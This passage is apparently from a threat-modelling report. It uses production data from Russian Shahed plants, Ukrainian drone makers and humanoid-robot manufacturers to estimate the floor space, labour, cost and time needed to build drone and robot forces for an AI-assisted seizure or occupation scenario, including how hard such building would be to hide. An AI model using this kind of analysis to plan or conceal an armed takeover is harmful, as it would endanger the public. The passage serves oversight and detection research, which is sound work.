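The plant's output per square metre has also risen a great deal. It made 5,760 drones in the first nine months of 2024, or 640 a month, according to Euromaidan Press. The two original buildings were the only main ones in use for nearly all of that time, so s was about 119 square metres. By early 2026, s had fallen to between 21 and 39 square metres. Extra workers and practice probably account for much of the improvement, but the plant had also moved some component work into other buildings, and the later output count may include simpler decoys. Anyone who needed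 a large force from a new factory in its first year would have to plan for a value of s closer to the 2024 figure.

### How quickly Russia built it

CSIS dates most of the buildings closely enough to show how long each stage took.

| Buildings | Area (m²) | Construction began | Outside complete | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two main buildings | 76,000 | March 2021 | April 2022 | September 2023 |
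| Facility 5 | 38,500 | August 2022 | April 2023 | April 2024 |
| Facility 11 | 52,200 | February 2023 | September 2023 | June 2024 |
| Facility 6 | 21,000 | November 2023 | October 2024 | August 2025 |

The building shells took seven to thirteen months to put up, and the three later facilities needed another nine to twelve months of fitting out before they were working. In the formula, T covers only the months after a facility starts working.

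The first two buildings took longer to come into use because they were built for another purpose. CSIS saw paving and equipment deliveries start in August 2022, which it regards as the start of fitting-out. Faragasso and Albright date the decision to make drones there to late 2022, so some of the August work may have been ordinary finishing. Russia reached regular production about ten months after that decision.

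Russia needed only ten months, but it had a lot of help. It started with two empty halls and a finished Iranian design. It could begin by reassembling complete drones shipped from Iran, then make the airframes and fit Iranian engines and electronics, and only later make most of the drone. About 200 employees and 100 students trained in Iran. According to the Post's documents, the cost of some parts of the project was 151 billion roubles (more than $2 billion at the time), over half of it for Iran. An AI system might replace the Iranian engineers and their drawings, but somebody would still have to provide and equip the halls.

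Expansion went faster once the plant was running. Workers began the two additional main buildings in March 2024 and finished them by about September. But CSIS's report of 5,500 drones a month came two and a half years after regular production started.

Construction has continued through 2026. The evidence for this comes from satellite images, not Ukrainian intelligence. Kyiv Post reports that Radio Liberty's analysis found the zone had grown by 340 hectares in the year to May 2026, and that work had begun in April on a further site of 450 hectares to the south. In September, the German newspaper Bild put the expansion at over 1,000 hectares. That is more than three times the size of the drone complex CSIS measured, but much of it is still a building site, so dividing it by current output would not give a meaningful figure for area per drone.

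Part of the new plant is being built underground. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* (2026) reports that Dnipro Osint, an independent analyst of satellite images, estimates the area of the underground workshops at about 42,000 square metres. That is more than a third of the area of the four main buildings. The analyst could measure the workshops because the digging was visible from above.

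### The workforce

The number of people making drones at Yelabuga is less certain than the floor space. The leaked plans called for 810 employees on each of three daily shifts, or 2,430 in all. With a target of 310 drones a month, that is nearly eight workers for every drone built per month. Faragasso and Albright found a plan with more than 1,100 people on the day shift, including designers, planners and support staff.

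The company struggled to fill those jobs. In December 2022, a manager complained that it had hired only 16 of the 479 people it needed for its drone projects, and in January almost three-quarters of the positions were still vacant. The company raised salaries and recruited students from its own technical college, some as young as 15 or 16, and young women from abroad, mostly from Africa. Many steps in making the airframe are simple enough for inexperienced people to learn on the job.

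Estimates of the current workforce rely mainly on counting dormitories. CSIS estimated that the 67 finished housing blocks could hold about 20,000 people. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2025 that the buildings would hold up to 40,000 when complete. All Eyes on Wagner's *Sanction Circumvention, Increased Production, Expanded and Militarised Facilities and More Foreign Labour* (2026), by a group of open-source investigators, gives a capacity of 71,000. These figures may overstate the workforce, because an unknown number of beds are empty or used by builders and employees of other factories in the zone. They may also understate it, because they leave out employees who live in nearby towns.

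Ukrainian military intelligence said in November 2025 that Russia planned to bring in about 12,000 North Korean workers by the end of the year, and All Eyes on Wagner cites claims ranging from 7,000 to 25,000. Ukrainska Pravda says the zone created 25,000 jobs in 2025 and probably employs tens of thousands of people, though it does not publish a total.

If 20,000 people make 5,500 drones a month, the factory needs 3.6 workers for each drone it makes per month. If they make 3,000, it needs 6.7, close to the ratio in the original plan. Depending on which figures are right, one drone takes about four to eight months of one person's work, which puts u between roughly 0.13 and 0.28. The labour requirement could be lower, because the dormitories probably house many people who don't work on drones.

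The original plan already had the production line running day and night, so robots that replaced these workers would save little floor space by working longer hours.

### Fire Point's dispersed production

Ukraine has reached a similar scale with a very different layout. Fire Point, a company founded after Russia's full-scale invasion began in 2022, makes the FP-1, a simply built, propeller-driven drone that can carry a 105-kilogram warhead 1,000 kilometres. It also makes the FP-2, which carries a heavier warhead about 200 kilometres.

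By its own account, Fire Point was making about 100 drones a day in August 2025. *Ukraine Is Producing 200 Long-Range Strike Drones a Day* (Khomenko, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the company's co-founder, Denys Shtilerman, said it could "calmly" make about 200 a day and could quickly double or triple that. In June, UNN's *Як Fire Point допомагає виснажувати російську воєнну машину* (2026) quoted its chief executive, Iryna Terekh, as saying that output had risen from 20 drones a month to 260 a day. At 200 a day, Fire Point would make about 6,000 a month, more than CSIS reports for Yelabuga, though some would be the shorter-range FP-2.

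These are the supplier's own claims, and Shtilerman's wording describes what the company can make, which may be more than it delivers. Militarnyi's *Fire Point Announces Production of 200 Drones per Day* gives a unit cost of about $50,000, so a full year at 200 a day would cost about $3.65 billion. The claims could be tested against the procurement accounts of Ukraine and its allies, which should show that spending if they were buying that many drones.

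Russian claims provide another check on Fire Point's figure. Russia says it shot down an average of about 11,000 Ukrainian drones a month in 2026. Fire Point says its drones carry out about 60 per cent of Ukraine's drone strikes, presumably meaning the long-range ones. Sixty per cent of 11,000 is 6,600, which is close to the company's own figure. But Fire Point and Russia both have reason to exaggerate, so the agreement is only weak support for that figure.

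Fire Point spreads the work over more than 50 sites so that a Russian strike on one will not stop production. On average, each site accounts for the equivalent of about 120 finished drones a month. The company keeps the locations secret, so outsiders cannot measure its floor space as they can Yelabuga's. If it needed the same 21 to 39 square metres for each drone made per month, the network would occupy between 126,000 and 234,000 square metres, or about 2,500 to 4,700 per site. A building that size could pass for an ordinary warehouse. Splitting up the work does not reduce the total floor space, and it adds deliveries between sites. The Ukrainian government also helps Fire Point keep its locations secret, but a company plotting against the state would not have that help.

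### What the drones cost

Published costs for the Shahed and its Russian copies differ more than tenfold, partly because some are prices Russia paid Iran and others are estimates of production cost. *From $300K to $70K* (Khomenko) describes the leaked documents that list the prices. *Russia ramps up drone war with more than 6,000 Shaheds monthly* (Babaiev, 2025) reports the two most recent estimates, which CNN took from a Ukrainian intelligence source and from CSIS.

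| Drone | Kind of figure | Cost per drone |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136 from Iran | Initial price | More than $370,000 |
| Shahed-136 from Iran | Price for an order of 2,000 | $290,000 |
| Shahed-136 from Iran | Price for an order of 6,000 | $193,000 |
| Geran-2 from Yelabuga | Russia's initial forecast of production cost | $48,000 |
| Geran-2 from Yelabuga | Production cost in April 2024 | About $80,000 |
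| Geran-2 from Yelabuga | Ukrainian intelligence estimate for 2025 | About $70,000 |
| Shahed-136 | CSIS estimate | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| Fire Point drones | Company figure | About $50,000 |

Euromaidan Press attributes the rise in the drone's cost from $48,000 to $80,000 to improvements in its design. Newer models may cost even more. Il Post reports that a Geran-4 Ukraine recovered intact has a Chinese jet engine that lets it fly at 600 kilometres an hour, compared with 180 for the older propeller-driven type.

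A Fire Point drone is a little under 30 per cent cheaper than a Shahed, based on Ukrainian intelligence's 2025 estimate of $70,000 for the Shahed. Militarnyi reports that the Fire Point drone costs a third as much as a Shahed, but this comparison is less fair because it implies a Shahed price of about $150,000, which is more than twice the Ukrainian estimate and closer to the old Iranian price.

Even at these lower prices, the drones soon cost more than the factory. If Yelabuga makes 3,000 Gerans a month at $70,000 each, it spends $210 million a month. Ten months of production would cost more than the 151 billion roubles in the original project estimate.

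### A Western comparison

Anduril, an American defence company, is building a factory called Arsenal-1 near Columbus, Ohio. In January 2025 it announced plans for 464,515 square metres of buildings and 4,000 jobs, with production to start in July 2026, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). The factory's first product is the Fury, a jet-powered uncrewed combat aircraft that returns to base and is much larger and more complicated than a Geran.

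Anduril has kept to its schedule so far. Production started in March 2026, and the first Fury came off the line on 27 July, 557 days after the announcement, according to Plant Services. Those 18 months are a useful benchmark for a well-funded company working openly in peacetime with state support. When the first Fury came off the line, the main hall was unfinished and the second building was still a shell, according to WYSU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026).

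The first building at Anduril's Arsenal-1 in Ohio has 775,000 square feet (about 72,000 square metres) of production space, according to Chomsky in *Anduril advances Arsenal-1 project in Ohio*. That is nearly the size of the two original buildings at Yelabuga, which made 640 drones a month in 2024. The Fury line can make up to 150 aircraft a year, or 12.5 a month, so even at full capacity the building would need about 5,800 square metres for each aircraft made per month.

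That figure overstates the space a Fury needs, because the line fills only part of the building. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Begins Production of 'Fury' Drones at New Arsenal-1 Factory* reports that production began with 22 workstations and 30 employees, and that Anduril plans to have about 250 employees there by the end of 2026. Anduril intends to make other products in the same building, including the Roadrunner, a small jet-powered drone. The full complex, with $910.5 million of investment and 4,008 jobs, is a target for 2035. The announced floor space includes buildings that Anduril has not yet built, so an estimate of Arsenal-1's current output based on it would be too high.

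## Small drones from workshops and dispersed plants

The quadcopters in the seizure case are far smaller and simpler than a Geran or a Fury, and people can assemble them almost anywhere. Ukraine makes millions of FPV drones a year in basements, warehouses and factories. Most of the evidence comes from journalists' visits, company statements and official totals, because the makers, like Fire Point, keep their addresses secret.

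### Capacity and output

At the start of 2026, Ukraine's defence industry could make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). More than 160 companies share that capacity, so the average company could make about 4,200 a month. At full capacity, that company would need about ten weeks to make the 10,000 drones in the seizure case, and the whole industry would need about 11 hours.

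Few companies are close to the average. Kramarenko's *‘General Chereshnya’ has doubled its drone production* cites General Cherry's co-founder as saying that the company makes more than 100,000 drones a month, about double its output a year earlier. TAF Industries told the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua in 2025 that it made up to 80,000 a month. If both figures are right, these two companies have more than a quarter of the national capacity, and the rest average about 3,100 drones a month.

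Ukraine makes fewer drones than it could. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* puts output in 2025 at at least 4 million drones of all kinds, and Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* puts FPV drones alone at about 3 million. Beardsley's *Ukraine’s DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (NPR, 2025) reports that a presidential adviser, Oleksandr Kamyshin, said in April 2025 that Ukraine could make up to 5 million FPV drones a year. By those figures, the factories used about 60 per cent of their FPV capacity. According to Just Security, the industry's private firms depend on state orders and cannot plan when those orders are unpredictable, which probably explains much of the unused capacity.

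Output has risen steeply in 2026, but nobody has published a reliable total. President Zelensky said in July that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). TechRadar reported the 10 million as capacity, not output. In late November Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated that the year's output of FPV drones alone would be 8 to 9 million (RBC-Ukraine, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). That would mean the factories were running at or near their January capacity, which is possible if they have since expanded.

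| Drones per year | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 2023 | Output, all kinds |
| 2.2 million | 2024 | Output, all kinds |
| At least 4 million | 2025 | Output, all kinds |
| About 3 million | 2025 | Output, FPV only |
| More than 8 million | Start of 2026 | Capacity, FPV only |
| 7 million | 2026 | Government plan, all kinds |
| 8 to 9 million | 2026 | Firsov's estimate of output, FPV only |
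| 10 million | July 2026 | Zelensky's figure, all kinds |

State purchases should be a firmer guide than capacity, because somebody has to count and pay for the drones, but reports of them need careful reading. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, describes a ministry statement that deliveries to its procurement agency had grown to almost 3.7 times their earlier level. That is a rise of almost 270 per cent, not the 370 in the headline, and it covers deliveries to one buyer rather than all production. h.ua's summary of the same statement, *Міноборони* (2026), applies the increase only to FPV drones. The ministry's online marketplace, where military units order equipment, had supplied more than a million drones and other items by mid-September, according to Ukrinform's *Військо від початку року отримало понад мільйон дронів та іншої техніки*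 (2026).

### A basement, an assembly line and a large manufacturer

The smallest producers work from homes. Beardsley visited a basement flat in Kyiv where volunteers make about 100 attack drones a month with pliers, tweezers and soldering irons. The supervisor used to be a barista and learned the work from online classes. A trainee who had arrived a couple of weeks earlier was already soldering motors to circuit boards. The volunteers test each drone in a metal cage in the middle of the room. Paper covers the windows, and a kindergarten is within earshot. The supervisor knew of at least 15 similar workshops in Kyiv.

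One such workshop would take more than eight years to make 10,000 drones. Sixteen would take about six months, but each would have its own staff, neighbours and deliveries.

Vyriy, one of Ukraine's best-known FPV makers, sped up assembly by moving to a production line. A single worker used to assemble four to six drones a day. Now nine people each do one step, such as building the frame, mounting the motors or fixing the wiring, and the line finishes a drone every three minutes, according to *A drone made every three minutes* (Volynskyi, 2026). In an eight-hour shift that makes 160 drones, or nearly 18 per worker, three to four times the old rate. With 22 shifts a month, the line would produce about 3,500 drones a month and 10,000 in just under three months. This assumes that it never stops for missing parts or faulty drones.

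Ukrainian Armored Vehicles, an established defence contractor, makes 20,000 UB60D drones a month, each fitted at the factory with a 60-millimetre mortar round as its warhead. Espreso's *Ukraine's UB60D combat drone output reaches 20,000 per month* (2026) reports that the company sells them in kits of 250. Forty kits, or 10,000 drones, would equal the force in the seizure case and represent half a month's output. The company reached this rate about five months after series production began in August 2025. Its chief executive said it could double or triple output with enough orders.

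The larger manufacturers also divide their production among separate sites, as Fire Point does with its long-range drones. TAF's 80,000 drones a month came from 20 sites, an average of 4,000 per site. Its founder, Oleksandr Yakovenko, told dev.ua that the company has to make batteries in one place and drones in another to survive the war, and that this makes quality control difficult.

### Floor space and staff

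Two American companies have published their factory floor space, which their Ukrainian counterparts keep secret. Neros was making about 1,500 FPV drones a month in a Los Angeles factory of 15,000 square feet (1,394 square metres) in July 2025, according to Defense News (2025). Its s is therefore 0.9 square metres for each drone made per month. PDW, of Huntsville, Alabama, opened a plant of 90,000 square feet (8,361 square metres) designed to make 5,000 FPV drones and 350 larger reconnaissance drones a month. Inside Unmanned Systems' *PDW Unveils New 90,000 Sq Ft Manufacturing Facility* reports that the plant also houses design and flight testing, which helps to explain its higher s of 1.6 square metres.

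Neros has a much bigger factory, of 23,226 square metres, in Torrance, California, and aims to make a million drones a year by 2028. At that rate s would fall to about 0.3. Neros may miss that goal, as it has missed an earlier one. In July 2025 it hoped to reach 10,000 drones a month by the end of that year. By August 2026 it had more than tripled its output, but only to about 1,200 a week, or 5,200 a month, and had moved the goal of 10,000 to the end of 2026, according to the trade news site DroneXL (2026).

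The smallest drone factory with a published floor space is a shipping container. In March, the Finnish company Sensofusion (2026) announced a Tactical Drone Factory with 3D printers, an electronics bench and a stock of parts, which it said could make about 50 interceptor drones a day. Defence Connect's *Sensofusion announces tactical drone factory shipping container* reports that it needs a crew of three and fits in a standard 20-foot container, which has a floor of about 15 square metres. The company was still preparing to launch it in May, according to Washington Examiner's *Finnish firm launching three-man drone factories for rapid, remote production* (2026), so the output is a sales claim. The claim is believable because it works out at about 17 drones per worker per day, almost the same as Vyriy's line.

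The US military is testing the idea on a larger drone, the LUCAS, an American copy of the Shahed. Altman (2026), in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*, reports that the company Machina has a $9 million contract to prove that its robots can build the drone at remote sites. The contract pays for a demonstration, so it is too early to say how much floor space or labour this method would save.

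The table compares these producers, assuming 22 eight-hour shifts a month for Vyriy and Sensofusion. The figure of about 1,000 staff for TAF comes from a separate 2025 dev.ua report, and the 500 for PDW is the number of jobs the company promised. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Producer | Drones per month | Workers | Drones per worker (u) | Floor space (m²) | Floor space per monthly drone (s) |
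|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv basement | 100 | About 4 | 25 | – | – |
| Vyriy, one line | 3,520 | 9 | 390 | – | – |
| Sensofusion container, advertised | 1,100 | 3 | 370 | 15 | 0.01 |
| TAF Industries, 20 sites | 80,000 | 1,000 | 80 | – | – |
| PDW, planned | 5,350 | 500 | 11 | 8,361 | 1.6 |
| Neros, July 2025 | 1,500 | – | – | 1,394 | 0.9 |
| Neros, 2028 target | 83,300 | – | – | 23,226 | 0.3 |

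The figures for u differ so much because they cover different kinds of workers. Vyriy's nine workers only assemble drones, while TAF's thousand employees include about a hundred IT specialists and presumably buyers, drivers and managers. TAF's figure of 80 is therefore a better guide to the size of a whole organisation. Someone planning in secret might do without sales staff, but would still have to buy, store and test everything.

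The container's tiny s has a similar weakness, because it covers the workbench and printers but no space to store a month's output of 1,100 drones. An s of 0.9 to 1.6 is more realistic for a working plant. Even so, a drone of this kind needs roughly 1/40 to 1/13 of the floor space that a Geran needs at Yelabuga.

### What the drones cost, and what autonomy adds

An ordinary Ukrainian FPV drone costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security. The manufacturer Ukrainian Armored Vehicles charges about $500 for one with a warhead. Neros, which does not use Chinese parts, sells its Archer for about $2,000, or $5,000 with a warhead and support equipment. Ten thousand armed drones would therefore cost about $5 million at the Ukrainian company's price or $50 million at Neros's, and a large AI company could afford either.

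Almost all these drones need human pilots, and a plotter with 10,000 drones would need thousands of trained people who might refuse to fly them.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian drone guidance company The Fourth Law, described five levels of autonomy in an interview for Latent Space's *The Next War Is Already Here. The West Isn't Ready*. At the lowest level, a human flies the drone towards the target and locks on to it, and the drone steers itself over the last few hundred metres. At higher levels the drone can drop bombs, find targets and decide to attack them, navigate, and finally take off and land by itself.

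The lowest level is already cheap. DroneXL (2026) reported in July that a Vyriy drone with The Fourth Law's TFL-1 guidance module cost 18,500 hryvnias, about $448, in September 2025. Azhnyuk said at the time that the module raised the price by roughly 10 per cent, which would be about $40. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* puts the added cost at $100, nearly 30 per cent of the cost of the rest of the drone. The difference matters little to the total, since even at $100 each, modules for 10,000 drones would cost $1 million.

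Drones that can see in the dark cost more. razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* lists a drone with the same module and a thermal camera at 48,000 hryvnias (about $1,160 at the same exchange rate), so ten thousand would cost $11.6 million.

Azhnyuk puts the hardware for full autonomy at hundreds of dollars per drone. If it added $300 to a $400 drone, the force would cost $7 million, excluding warheads and software development. In the Forethought scenario, the AI would write and test the software.

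Guidance could also reduce the number of drones the factory has to make. Azhnyuk said that one brigade's success rate rose from 20 to 71 per cent once its drones could steer themselves at the end of the flight. At the higher rate, 2,000 successful strikes would take about 2,800 drones instead of 10,000. But Azhnyuk sells the system, and one brigade is a small sample. Pilots also chose the targets and flew the drones most of the way, so the results give little idea of how well a drone would do at the harder task of finding a particular minister in a city.

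### What assembly leaves out

The workers on Vyriy's line start with ready-made motors, cameras, circuit boards and batteries. In the Kyiv basement, the frames and propellers arrive in boxes. Most of the manufacturing happens elsewhere, in plants that wind motors, fill battery cells and make chips.

Ukrainian companies have moved some of that work in-house. Vyriy announced in 2025 that it had made drones entirely from Ukrainian-sourced parts, though the claim may not cover the chips and raw materials in those parts. Azhnyuk said his companies were about to start building two semiconductor plants to make sensors for thermal cameras. TAF planned to spend over €10 million on an electronics line that would make more than 250,000 items a month and create more than 100 jobs, according to dev.ua. But Odessa Journal's *TAF Drones production in Ukraine expands its team* reports that a TAF-linked business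 has also imported more than 120,000 sets of FPV parts. Most Ukrainian makers still depend on Chinese components.

The Neros expansion gives an idea of what it costs to make more of a drone's parts in-house. In November 2026 the Pentagon offered the company a conditional loan of up to $450 million to help it make motors, radios, flight electronics, sensors and batteries as well as complete drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Offers Up to $450 Million Loan* (2026). Comoglio's *Neros Signs Up to $450M Conditional OSC Loan to Expand Drone Output* (2026) reports that $165 million in equity brings the project's total to $615 million. That is more than 12 times the price of 10,000 complete Archer systems. Neros also wants to supply other manufacturers, so a builder who needed only 10,000 drones could spend much less. But such a builder would probably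 find it far easier to buy the parts, and the sellers would then know about the purchase.

### Why a secret builder would have a harder time

A builder who bought the parts and had six months for production would need to make about 1,700 drones a month to reach 10,000. At the output per square metre of Neros's first factory and PDW's plant, that would take roughly 1,500 to 2,600 square metres, about the size of a supermarket. It would take about 20 people at TAF's output per worker and about 150 at PDW's. A German-Ukrainian joint venture in Germany is already working at about half that monthly rate. It occupies a section of a warehouse, according to RFE/RL, and is due to deliver 10,000 drones in 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine to receive 10,000 drones produced jointly with Germany in 2026* (2026).

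A lack of space is therefore unlikely to stop anyone. But a coup plotter could not count on the support these drone makers have. Two governments back the joint venture, and Zelensky visited it and announced its output himself. Ukraine's workshops, like Fire Point, hide their locations from Russia, but their own government buys drones and wants the industry to grow. Neighbours who notice soldering fumes and papered-over windows have good reason to keep quiet, and the volunteers work unpaid because they believe in the cause.

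New drone companies are also common in wartime Ukraine. OSW counted 183 new aerospace firms in 2024 and another 107 in the first four months of 2025, so one more attracts little attention. In a peacetime country with few drone makers, the same workshop would be more unusual, and a neighbour or supplier would have more reason to wonder who the customer was.

Explosives are a separate obstacle. The volunteers in Kyiv never handle them, because soldiers attach the charges at the front. TAF, despite its size and military customers, had to apply for permits to import, store and sell explosives before it could supply drones with warheads. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's plans list warheads separately from drones, with 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026 and 7.8 million warheads for drones of various types. A basement that makes 100 airframes a month therefore still depends on the army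 for the explosives that turn them into weapons.

Ukrainian makers also rely on the army to find faults in their drones. Just Security reports that some brigades rework up to half the drones they receive before using them, and that engineers send back modified versions within weeks. A secret builder would have no such customers and would have to find faults through private testing, which takes time and somewhere to fly. Vyriy tests its drones in a field outside Kyiv, where Beardsley could hear the motors. A builder who skipped the tests would need more spare drones to allow for failures in use, which means a larger L in the formula.

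A security service can miss a hundred small drones until they take off. In June 2025 Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb launched 117 FPV drones, which Just Security says cost about $117,000, against air bases deep inside Russia, and damaged or destroyed more than 40 aircraft. But a foreign state organised the operation, with its own territory to prepare in and its own supply of weapons, and the seizure case needs about 85 times as many drones.

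A company that already makes drones for the military would avoid many of these difficulties. At its August 2026 rate, Neros would make 10,000 drones in just over eight weeks. Its factory's purpose is public, so the useful evidence would be records of how many drones the company made, how many the army received, and who obtained the warheads.

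## Ground robots and humanoids: factory plans and actual output

The occupation case requires 200,000 ground robots. The most versatile option is humanoids, which have two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. Makers have shipped them in quantity only since 2025. By most counts, all the humanoids shipped since then would make up little more than a quarter of that force.

### How many humanoids exist

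The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Another firm, Counterpoint, counted 16,000 installed, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026).

Estimates of global humanoid shipments for the first half of 2026 differ much more. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts the total at about 19,100, while Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts it at more than 22,000. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) cites the research firm IDC's figure of nearly 25,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a Chinese industry committee's count of more than 40,000 from China alone. The latest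 quarterly figure, also from Counterpoint, is more than 16,000 for the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

| Period | World total | AgiBot | Unitree | UBTech | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 13,000 | 5,168 | 4,200 | 1,000 | Omdia |
| 2025 | 16,000 | About 5,000 | About 4,300 | Over 800 | Counterpoint |
| First half of 2026 | About 19,100 | – | – | – | Reported by TechNode |
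| First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 | 9,700 | Over 7,000 | About 1,000 | Counterpoint |
| First half of 2026 | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | – | – | IDC |
| First half of 2026 | Over 40,000, China only | – | – | – | Chinese industry committee |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Over 16,000 | – | – | – | Counterpoint |

An industry committee has reason to prefer a high number. The researchers may also disagree about which wheeled machines with arms count as humanoids.

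American makers are far behind the three Chinese leaders in the table. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* reports that Figure, Agility and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 robots in 2025. In *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, former Google and Airbus employee Andreas Urbanski puts the total for all American makers at fewer than 500. Both can be right only if all three companies shipped close to 150 robots, since three times 150 is already 450.

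Counterpoint's third-quarter figure works out at about 5,300 robots a month. At that rate, the world's humanoid factories would need just over three years to make the 200,000 robots for the occupation force. But output is growing quickly. TechNode cites forecasts of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 by 2030. If the 2030 figure is for a single year, building the force would then take less than five months of world production.

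Most of the robots shipped so far would make poor guards. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 18 per cent, or about 4,000 robots, went to manufacturing and warehouses. Small models dominate the entertainment and research market. One of them, Unitree's G1, is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms.

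### Plans, plants and prices

Tesla has the most ambitious production plan. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company has installed most of a line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million Optimus humanoids a year, or about 20,000 a week. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October that reaching that rate would take at least another year. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the line was making several hundred a week in August.

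If "several hundred" means 500 a week, Tesla was at 2.5 per cent of its planned rate of 20,000 a week. Making 200,000 robots would take nearly eight years at 500 a week, compared with ten weeks at the planned rate.

The table compares the makers' plans with what they have delivered. The plans for Figure and Agility, and all the prices, come from the companies' own announcements between 2023 and 2025.

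| Maker | Announced capacity or target | Actual output | Price per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla (Optimus) | 1 million a year | Several hundred a week, August 2026 | $20,000 to $30,000 (long-term aim) |
| Figure (BotQ plant) | 12,000 a year | 150 to 500 in 2025 | – |
| Agility (RoboFab plant) | 10,000 a year | 150 to 500 in 2025 | – |
| UBTech (Walker S) | 5,000 in 2026 | About 1,000 in the first half of 2026, all models | – |
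| Unitree (G1) | – | Over 7,000 in the first half of 2026, all humanoids | From $16,000 |
| AgiBot | – | 9,700 in the first half of 2026 | – |
| 1X (NEO) | – | – | $20,000 |

Few makers publish both the floor area and the capacity of a plant. Agility did in 2023, when it announced RoboFab in Salem, Oregon. The plant would cover 70,000 square feet (about 6,500 square metres), employ more than 500 people and have the capacity to make 10,000 robots a year. At full capacity, s would be 7.8 square metres for each robot made per month, and the plant would make about 1.7 robots a month per worker. But if all the robots Agility shipped in 2025 came from RoboFab, it was making between 13 and 42 a month, which puts s between 160 and 520 square metres.

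Tesla's plan suggests a similar figure at full capacity. The Fremont plant has about 5.3 million square feet (492,000 square metres) of floor space, most of it for cars. Even if Optimus took over the whole plant, s would fall to 5.9 square metres for each robot built per month at an output of a million robots a year. This excludes the space suppliers need to make the parts.

About 8 square metres is therefore a reasonable value of s for a humanoid assembly plant running at full rate. This is five to nine times the figure for FPV drones, but well below the 21 to 39 square metres for a Geran. No humanoid maker is known to have run a plant of this kind at full capacity, so the figure is less certain than those for drones.

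Buying 200,000 robots would cost $3.2 billion at Unitree's price and $4 billion to $6 billion at Tesla's target price. A Western builder might pay more, because the RUSI commentary puts the cost of parts for Western robots at nearly three times the Chinese level. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid costs $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price spread over its life, and that this could fall below $1 once production grows. If each robot worked 120 hours a week, the occupation force would cost about $22 billion a year at $18 an hour and $1.2 billion at $1, and the largest technology companies could already afford either amount.

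### What the robots can do without an operator

The robots' abilities are a more serious limit than their price. Tesla uses most of its Optimus robots for testing, training and data collection. Those working in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas, according to Lambert. Tesla plans to sell a different version from the one it is building now, and that version still has to pass stricter durability tests. Musk does not expect to deliver robots to outside customers until around the end of 2027.

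Tesla's engineers say the hand is one of the hardest parts because its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but tough enough for constant use. Musk also said that the robot's AI needs work, and that many of his competitors' impressive demonstrations are scripted routines that would fail in the real world. But Lambert thinks at least two of those competitors, XPeng and Boston Dynamics, are as far along as Tesla.

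Chinese robots have more customers, but mostly for narrow jobs. Counterpoint Research reports groups of AgiBot's G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and Galbot robots in pharmacies. It considers handling materials, sorting and inspection the most practical industrial uses so far. Such tasks, done in familiar places, are somewhat like patrolling a fence or watching a doorway. Searching an unfamiliar flat while the occupants object is much harder. The RUSI commentary cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that AI robots still fail nine out of ten everyday tasks.

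Robots' abilities could improve faster than the factories can grow. Counterpoint describes a new generation of control software that both chooses movements and predicts what will happen next, and copes better with unfamiliar situations. A software improvement could also reach robots already in service, though it would not fix worn fingers or gears.

Musk said one remaining problem is making sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. Durability matters a great deal to an occupier, because the number of robots it must replace each month is the size of its force divided by a robot's average working life in months.

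| Average working life | Replacements per month for a force of 200,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 200,000 |
| 6 months | 33,300 |
| 12 months | 16,700 |
| 50 months | 4,000 |

The last row corresponds to the 2 per cent monthly loss in the earlier example of an occupying force. If the robots lasted a year, replacing them would take about three times the world's third-quarter output. If they lasted a month, replacing them would take more than twice the planned output of Tesla's line.

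### Military ground robots

Most ground robots that armies use are not humanoids. Ukrainian officials said in 2025 that they planned to field about 15,000 ground robots that year. Even if all of them were delivered, they would be only 7.5 per cent of the number in the occupation case. Most of Ukraine's ground robots are wheeled or tracked vehicles that carry supplies or wounded soldiers, and a person steers them remotely. The robot that took prisoners in January 2026 shows that an armed machine can make people surrender, but it is a single case from a battlefield.

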